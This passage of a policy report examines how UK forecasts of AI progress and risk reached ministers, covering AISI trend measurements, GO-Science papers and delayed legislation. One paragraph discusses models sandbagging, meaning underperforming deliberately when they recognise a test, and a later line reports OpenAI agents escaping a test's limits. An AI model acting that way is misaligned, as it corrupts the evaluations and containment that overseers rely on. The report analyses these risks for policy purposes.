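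Measured trends are especially useful for predicting when one group of models will match another. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Once AISI has tested a new closed model, officials can therefore estimate when criminals will be able to download something similar. For Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, the estimate would have been between August and November. Attackers using cheap open models became much more active from September. A warning based on the lag would have been well timed, although the newest open models may not have caused the rise, since the attacks exploited no new weaknesses.

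The case against relying on trends is that a trend doesn't show when it will change. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 8 hours, and officials want to know whether the horizon will pass 60 hours within a year. At a doubling time of 4.7 months it will reach only 47 hours, so a minister who looks only at the trend will conclude that it won't. But suppose forecasters give a 20 per cent chance that the doubling time lengthens to 8 months, 50 per cent that it stays the same and 30 per cent that it shortens to 3 months (these probabilities are invented). At 3 months the horizon would reach 128 hours, so the chance of passing 60 hours is 30 per cent, which is too high to ignore.

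AISI's statistical checks do not cover this risk. AISI found that leaving out any one model changed its estimate from 4.7 months to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate of past growth is therefore fairly robust, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 broke the trend soon afterwards.

A slowdown could be harder to notice than a jump. Six months after models reach an 8-hour horizon, the horizon would be about 19 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months and about 13 hours if it doubled every 8 months. AISI has only six tasks that take experts 8 hours or longer, so it might not be able to tell these results apart. Officials could keep planning for rapid progress for many months after it had slowed.

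Models may also distort the measurements by deliberately doing badly when they recognise a test, which researchers call sandbagging. For the Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no model reasoning about doing badly on purpose, though in a few cases a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. When the institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a year later, the model suspected that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, according to Faisal. That figure measures suspicion rather than sandbagging, and it comes from a different kind of exercise. But if models did begin to hide their abilities, AISI's curve would flatten, and officials could mistake a dangerous development for a slowdown in progress.

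Forecasters could help with some of these problems if AISI asked them to predict its test results. Before testing a new model, AISI could ask its staff and outsiders for probabilities on the model's time horizon, then score their forecasts within weeks. Ministers would then see the measured trend alongside the estimated chance that it will break, from forecasters whose recent accuracy they could check. If a model performed far below what good forecasters had expected, AISI would also have a reason to look for sandbagging before announcing that progress had slowed.

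## What reached ministers, and did it affect their decisions?

In April 2026 two ministers told business leaders how fast AI capabilities were doubling, using a trend that AISI had measured. Few other official judgments about AI can be traced to ministers as clearly. Ministers receive far more advice than they act on, and they often cite advice to support decisions they have already made, so a quotation in a speech is weak evidence that the advice influenced them.

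A judgment passes a stricter test if it was available before the decision, a minister received it, the minister repeated it, and the decision changed because of it. The last condition is the hardest to show, because it requires evidence of what the minister would otherwise have done, such as an earlier plan. Ministers can also act on advice without repeating it, and the government normally keeps cabinet papers closed for 20 years, so a judgment that fails the test may still have had an influence that outsiders can't yet see.

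| Judgment | Available in time | Minister who received it | Repeated | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk papers, October 2023 | Probably, as drafts | Sunak | In part | Not shown |
| Lords committee's likelihoods, February 2024 | Yes | Donelan | No | Not shown |
| Chronic Risks Analysis, July 2025 | Yes | McFadden | In general terms | Not shown |
| AISI's cyber trend, early 2026 | Yes | Kendall and Jarvis | Yes | Probably, in advice to businesses |
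| GO-Science's scenarios, June 2026 | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| AISI directors' letter, November 2026 | Yes | Burnham | Its main worry | Too early to tell |

### Sunak's speech and the founding of the institute

Rishi Sunak presented the government's three risk papers, so they reached a minister. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) listed dangers such as AI-assisted weapons, terrorism and fraud, and said that "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely.

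Sunak's phrase "most unlikely" could mean very unlikely, or just the least likely danger on his list. GO-Science had written that many experts considered an existential threat "highly unlikely", a phrase to which intelligence analysts attach percentages. Sunak kept the general sense but dropped that wording. He also told the public not to lose sleep over the risk and said that some experts thought it would never happen.

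He said that leaders had to act, however unlikely the risks were, because the consequences would be so serious. That conclusion holds whether the chance is 10 per cent or 1 in 10,000, so no forecast in the papers could have overturned it. A probability would, however, have helped him decide how much to spend.

Sunak used the speech to announce the AI Safety Institute, but it is hard to credit the papers with that decision because he had already put £100 million into the taskforce that became the institute. The government said the papers were meant to inform discussions at the following week's summit, which officials had clearly been planning for some time. GO-Science had been consulting experts since April 2023, so Sunak or his advisers may have seen its findings early, but no published document shows that they did.

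The papers are consistent with Sunak's choice of policy, but they do less to explain why he decided to act. They stressed how little anyone knew about future models, and Sunak asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. Setting up an institute to test models was a natural response to that lack of knowledge. His proposal for an international panel of experts, modelled on the IPCC, led to the International AI Safety Report.

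### What the advisers believed

Matt Clifford, who advised Sunak on AI and helped to prepare the summit, told TalkTV in June 2023 that within two years models could create threats capable of killing many people. He gave no probability.

Paul Christiano, an American safety researcher, sat on the taskforce's advisory board. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, released the day before the summit, he put the chance of AI able to build a vast array of solar collectors around the sun at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. Numerical timelines from people so close to the British government are rare. Ministers could have obtained a forecast from him, but the interview does not show that any of them asked for one.

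Clifford's later career is a reason to be cautious about explaining policy by advisers' timelines. He had served a government that emphasised AI's dangers, and in July 2024 the new Labour government, which emphasised its opportunities, asked him to write a plan for using AI to promote growth. Ministers' priorities had changed much more than their source of advice.

### The Lords' likelihoods

In February 2024 a House of Lords committee put likelihoods and dates on existential risk, which GO-Science had avoided doing. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), concluded that such risks would almost certainly not materialise within three years and were "highly likely" not to within ten. It also judged that catastrophes causing more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage were not likely within three years.

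The committee's wording has the same problem as GO-Science's. On the intelligence yardstick, "highly likely not" leaves a 10 to 20 per cent chance that an existential risk will materialise by early 2034. Yet the committee also called the overall likelihood a "remote chance", which means no more than about 5 per cent. These estimates conflict, because the chance of something ever happening can't be smaller than its chance of happening within ten years.

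The committee probably didn't intend the higher figure, since it called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" in its summary. It used the yardstick's terms without saying that it was using the yardstick's percentages, so a minister who wanted a number would have had to guess.

The committee's evidence is easier to trace. It cited the government's main summit paper for surveys that gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035, but the paper had said "more than" 10 per cent. The Lords committee also quoted Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to fix the main shortcomings of current systems. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, saw no strong existential risk from language models. The committee did not explain how it got from this evidence to "highly likely".

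The committee's most useful finding came from Angela McLean, the Chief Scientific Adviser, who told it that the government had well-understood warning indicators for a pandemic but had not spelled out equivalents for the more catastrophic AI risks. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot". It asked the institute to publish such indicators as an immediate priority and the government to publish a register of AI risks.

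Donelan (2024), then the technology secretary, replied in April, and the UK Government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'* (2024) came out on 2 May. In its section on risk, Donelan neither accepted nor disputed the committee's likelihoods, and she did not mention warning indicators. She described an AI Risk Register, run by a team in her department and covering both immediate and catastrophic risks, but did not promise to publish it.

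The committee's judgments therefore reached a minister but went no further. AISI published indicators of AI progress in October 2025, 20 months after the committee's request. But these track how close AI is to automating cognitive work, and nothing published shows that the committee prompted them.

The peers debated the committee's findings on 21 November 2024. Patrick Vallance, the science minister and McLean's predecessor as Chief Scientific Adviser, answered for the government. The official record, Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), shows that he described existential risk by citing the views of three famous people. Yann LeCun of Meta thought the fears "preposterously ridiculous", Geoffrey Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis wanted a middle way.

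A listener could easily have concluded that the experts were too divided to offer any guidance. Vallance knew the workings of government better than almost any minister, yet he used neither the committee's likelihoods nor any of the surveys in the 2023 papers. He said that a central team was examining whether and when AI might cause harm autonomously. This was the right question for a forecaster, but he did not answer it.

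### What Labour's ministers said about AGI

Ministers continued to describe AGI as uncertain but serious. In December 2025 the AI minister wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence, but that people must take the possibility seriously. Seven weeks later, the minister used almost the same words about AGI in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). This description is accurate, but it would have been equally accurate in 2023, and it would fit whether the chance of AGI was 5 per cent or 60 per cent.

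In the absence of an official estimate, peers offered their own timelines. On 8 January 2026, one peer wanted urgent action, fearing that there might be only about five years to protect humanity from superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). On 3 February, Lord Ranger, a Conservative, said that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, if at all, and welcomed the government's proportionate approach to regulation (Hansard, 2026).

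Lord Ranger's dates fall at the early end of the range in the surveys that GO-Science cited in 2023, but they are not absurd. The surveys gave the dates by which researchers saw an even chance of human-level AI, so there is a substantial chance that it arrives earlier. Schneider had warned that non-experts would fill the gap in this way.

In *24 Months*, Liz Kendall, technology secretary until July 2026, argued that the next two years would shape Britain's place in the world like no other period in living memory. She relied on a trend in the computing power used to train frontier models, which she wrote had grown fourfold to fivefold a year for over a decade. Epoch AI, which GO-Science cites heavily, published the same range in 2024, so her figure probably came from Epoch's work, directly or through officials.

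The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, gives a much faster rate. It says the computing power used to train AI was doubling every three to four months, which is 8- to 16-fold growth a year. Over Kendall's 24 months, computing power would grow 16- to 25-fold at her rate and 64- to 256-fold at the rate in the analysis. Ministers who used both documents would have had estimates up to 16 times apart, without any sign that they conflicted.

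### Does AI risk get a likelihood score?

The government normally compares dangers through the National Risk Register, the public version of its internal assessment. The register scores acute risks, which are emergencies such as a pandemic or a power failure, for likelihood and impact. AI as a whole is instead one of 26 long-term problems in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, and has no likelihood score.

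In their joint analysis, the Cabinet Office and GO-Science said that probabilistic assessment is "less effective" for chronic risks because they are systemic and enduring. This makes sense for many of the 26 risks. Britain's population, for example, is already ageing, so it is more useful to ask how fast it will age and with what effects than how likely it is to age.

AI poses both chronic risks, such as bias and the gradual loss of some kinds of office work, and risks of single events, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. The UK Government links AI to acute risks, including cyberattacks and attacks with chemical or biological weapons, but doesn't estimate how much more likely AI makes them. A minister can therefore look up the official score for such an attack but can't tell how much AI contributes to it.

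The AI entry also presents benefits as more certain than harms. It describes huge productivity gains as "likely", while nearly all the future dangers "could" or "may" happen. It does not mention loss of control over AI, a danger Sunak had named in a speech less than two years earlier. The entry cites GO-Science's 2023 paper to describe what AI can already do, but does not cite the paper's warnings about the future.

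The analysis reached at least one minister, because Pat McFadden, who was in charge of the Cabinet Office, wrote the foreword. He mentioned Britain's reputation for safe and responsible use of AI, and said the government planned another edition before the end of the Parliament, which could last until 2029. No published decision on AI refers to the analysis.

There is even less evidence that ministers saw or used GO-Science's 2026 scenarios. The health department is the only documented user, and its published example does not name any minister who saw the results. Andy Burnham broke up DSIT the month after the scenarios appeared, so some of their intended readers soon changed jobs.

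### The law that did not arrive

In the November 2024 debate, Vallance said the government would place binding requirements on the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. He linked this to the possible arrival of "true artificial general intelligence", adding that "we are not there yet". He said the law would focus on "systems that are coming tomorrow" and that the government would hold a consultation first.

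By September 2025 Labour faced mounting criticism for failing to deliver the regulation it had promised, according to City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK's broken AI policy*. In January 2026, 14 months after Vallance's speech, the Labour peer Baroness Ritchie was still asking about the promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). That May, Narayan told MPs that the government was making AI development responsible through AISI, a wider industry for checking AI products, and regulation at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. These measures did not include new duties for the developers of frontier models.

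The timeline for AGI mattered more for the decision about when to legislate than for any other. Conservative ministers had said they would not rush to legislate before they understood the risks, and Donelan accepted that every country would eventually need binding rules. Waiting for better evidence does little harm if AGI is 25 years away, but if it is three years away, a government that spends a year consulting and another passing a law may have rules in place only just in time. Ministers from both parties chose to wait, but their published reasons do not include an estimate of how long they had.

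A forecast would not necessarily have favoured legislation. A minister who expected AGI within three years might have decided that Parliament would be too slow and funded testing or an agreement with the United States instead. But the minister would have based that choice on a stated assumption, which Parliament could have challenged and later ministers could have revised.

### Other explanations

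Company leaders reached ministers early and in person. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) describes how Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser who had worked with Sam Altman, heard that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their own models were doing. De Zoete arranged the same briefing for the British government.

In early 2023 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Sunak and played him a convincing fake of the Prime Minister's voice. The meeting was probably before GO-Science began consulting its experts, and certainly months before it published anything. The fake also needed no explanation, unlike GO-Science's long paper.

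Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has had the longest access. He briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened humanity's existence. Keir Starmer, while leader of the opposition, was "blown away" by meetings with him, according to Crowther in *AI Minister Kanishka Narayan*. In November 2024, the month of the Lords debate, Vallance introduced Hassabis to Starmer's cabinet, where he described AI as a way to get economic growth and a more productive state.

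Simon Case, then cabinet secretary, told Dunn that ministers had just discovered how hard governing was, and that the presentations made them think AI "could deliver". This is the most direct testimony on record that anything said about AI's future changed ministers' minds. Case was in the room, but he was speaking more than a year later. Most of Dunn's other sources are anonymous, and Dunn is openly critical of the government's enthusiasm.

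Even this case does not clearly pass the fourth step. Dunn says the government's commitment to AI began at that meeting, but the government had asked Clifford for his growth plan four months earlier. Hassabis may have persuaded the rest of the cabinet to support a policy that Starmer already favoured.

Company access and official advice also overlap. Hassabis was among those who helped GO-Science with its 2023 paper. If Sunak's views resembled the paper's, he might have taken them from the paper, from Hassabis directly, or from both. The paper's readers, however, also got the views of sceptics and a warning about commercial motives.

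Companies wanted different things. A former official remembered Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complaining that the focus on safety was putting people off AI. Sunak went ahead with the summit anyway, so industry pressure alone can't explain his policy.

Public letters also reached ministers. In his speech, Sunak quoted a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of experts earlier in 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gave no probability or date. A short sentence with famous signatories is much easier to use in a speech than a survey with caveats, and Sunak quoted this one word for word but only paraphrased his government's own papers.

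New models and accidents also get attention. Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses in the same month that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the model may have prompted their letter, and they may only have taken a number from AISI's trend. In September 2026 the Commons science committee wrote to Narayan to ask about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test in July, according to the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). GO-Science had warned in 2023 that models might become more autonomous, but the committee sent this letter only after an escape had happened.

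Diplomacy helps explain the form policy took. Britain had no leading AI model of its own because Google had bought DeepMind in 2014. Dunn argues that Sunak therefore had little choice but to bring other countries together. Under Starmer, a Downing Street spokesperson said Britain had to have a stronger AI partnership with the United States, where Donald Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety. That may have made a British law on American companies less attractive, although Dunn cites no minister who gave this as the reason for delaying it.

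One way to compare these explanations is to look at how policy changed between 2023 and early 2026. Over that period, many forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive moved earlier, and measured progress sped up. If forecasts of danger had driven policy, ministers should have become more eager to regulate. Instead, they put more emphasis on growth and put off the promised law. Kendall (2026), in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*, called AI the engine of economic and "hard" power and said that Britain was in a race.

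That comparison counts against forecasts of danger, but not against forecasts in general. Kendall used rapid growth in computing power as a reason to hurry, as a campaigner for regulation might. A minister can use the same trend to argue for racing ahead or for pausing, depending on whether they are more afraid of falling behind or of losing control.

A private forecast may also have reached Whitehall. When Dunn asked a senior government adviser how AI would transform Britain, the adviser used the phrase "situational awareness" and referred him to Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had written a widely read essay predicting billions of superhuman AI agents by the end of the decade. If officials were taking timelines from an essay like that, ministers could have benefited from a second opinion from forecasters whose past predictions had been scored.

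### Why numbers rarely get through

Ministers do repeat numbers about AI when the numbers are in pounds. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute said AI could save the government £37 billion a year, and in 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, spoke of "a £45bn jackpot". The June 2025 Spending Review gave AI £2 billion in new funding. Clifford had already warned that the only way to find out whether such savings existed was to rebuild parts of the state.

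These savings estimates are also forecasts, and are at least as uncertain as a date for AGI. But they were useful to ministers, who were already looking for ways to improve services without much money. A minister told that there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2030 still does not know what to do next. Acting on that forecast also offers little political reward, because few voters will thank a government for preparing for something that does not happen.

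The Americans whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed also commonly complained that decision-makers lacked interest in probabilities. According to Arc Digital, Tetlock has suggested that US intelligence agencies' forecasting tournaments lapsed because they exposed how inaccurate senior analysts were. Tetlock designed the winning method, so he has an interest in that explanation, but it fits what the interviewees said about threatened careers.

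Laura Gilbert met similar resistance in Downing Street, where she built a data science team after Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser, set out to break the civil service's monopoly on advice. *Predicting the Future* (Pignataro, 2026) reports a talk in which she described how policy experts dismissed her models. She concluded that experts often rely on personal confidence rather than accuracy. She recommended mixed teams, more practice with numerical information and watching for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears.

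AI timelines need care because ministers may anchor on the first date they hear. A forecast of 2035 may seem cautious to a minister who first heard "2027" from an executive, but alarmist to one who first heard "2060". Officials could reduce this effect by giving ministers several groups' probabilities for the same event together.

Gilbert urged technologists to stop trying to guess what would happen next and to ask how to build the future they wanted. That is sound advice for someone designing a public service, but it is less useful to a minister deciding how to respond to AI that American and Chinese companies are building, because Britain has limited control over what they do.

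The Behavioural Insights Team asked departments to send in their own questions, so that someone would be waiting for each answer. PHIA may have done the same on Cosmic Bazaar, but its one known AI question was not tied to any published British decision.

### The missing route to the cabinet table

In the Institute for Government study *Putting analysis and assessment at the heart of government*, Hodgkin and Kelsey (2024) compared how national security and domestic analysis reach ministers. They drew on interviews and two roundtables, and did not examine AI policy in particular.

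National security analysis has a clear route to ministers. The Joint Intelligence Committee can require departments to submit their analysis. It agrees a common position, records any disagreements and passes its conclusions to ministers through regular meetings of the National Security Council, where its chair has a guaranteed seat. Ministers can then discuss what to do without first arguing about whose facts to believe.

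Domestic policy has no equivalent. In 2024 the Cabinet Office's data and analysis centre had about 100 people and led on foresight with GO-Science, but it served no particular committee and had no guaranteed seat. Domestic Cabinet committees often met at short notice, and ministers effectively took many decisions outside them. During the pandemic, departments shared analysis selectively to support their own positions.

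AI falls on both sides of this divide. Judgments about AI and cyberattacks can reach ministers through the security system, but those about jobs or the arrival of AGI have no set route. The public record is consistent with this. The only numerical trend that ministers clearly repeated in official advice was about hacking, and there is no public record of a minister reading GO-Science's scenarios, which cover jobs, public attitudes and international relations. But cyber trends are also easier to measure and more obviously urgent, so the route may not be the main reason for the difference.

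Hodgkin and Kelsey proposed a new centre that would give the Prime Minister and cabinet a single authoritative view of the evidence, including the range of probabilities, on a few large problems that span departments. AI would have been an obvious candidate. The centre could have commissioned trends from AISI, scenarios from GO-Science and probabilities from a crowd of forecasters, without needing forecasters of its own, and then explained to ministers why the three differed.

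The July 2026 reorganisation partly addressed this by moving AISI into the Cabinet Office. Four months later the institute's directors wrote directly to Burnham, who warned in public that AI could outpace human control and called for global action. Their warning reached him quickly, but a letter depends on someone deciding to write it, whereas the Joint Intelligence Committee's chair has a regular place at meetings even when there is nothing alarming to report.
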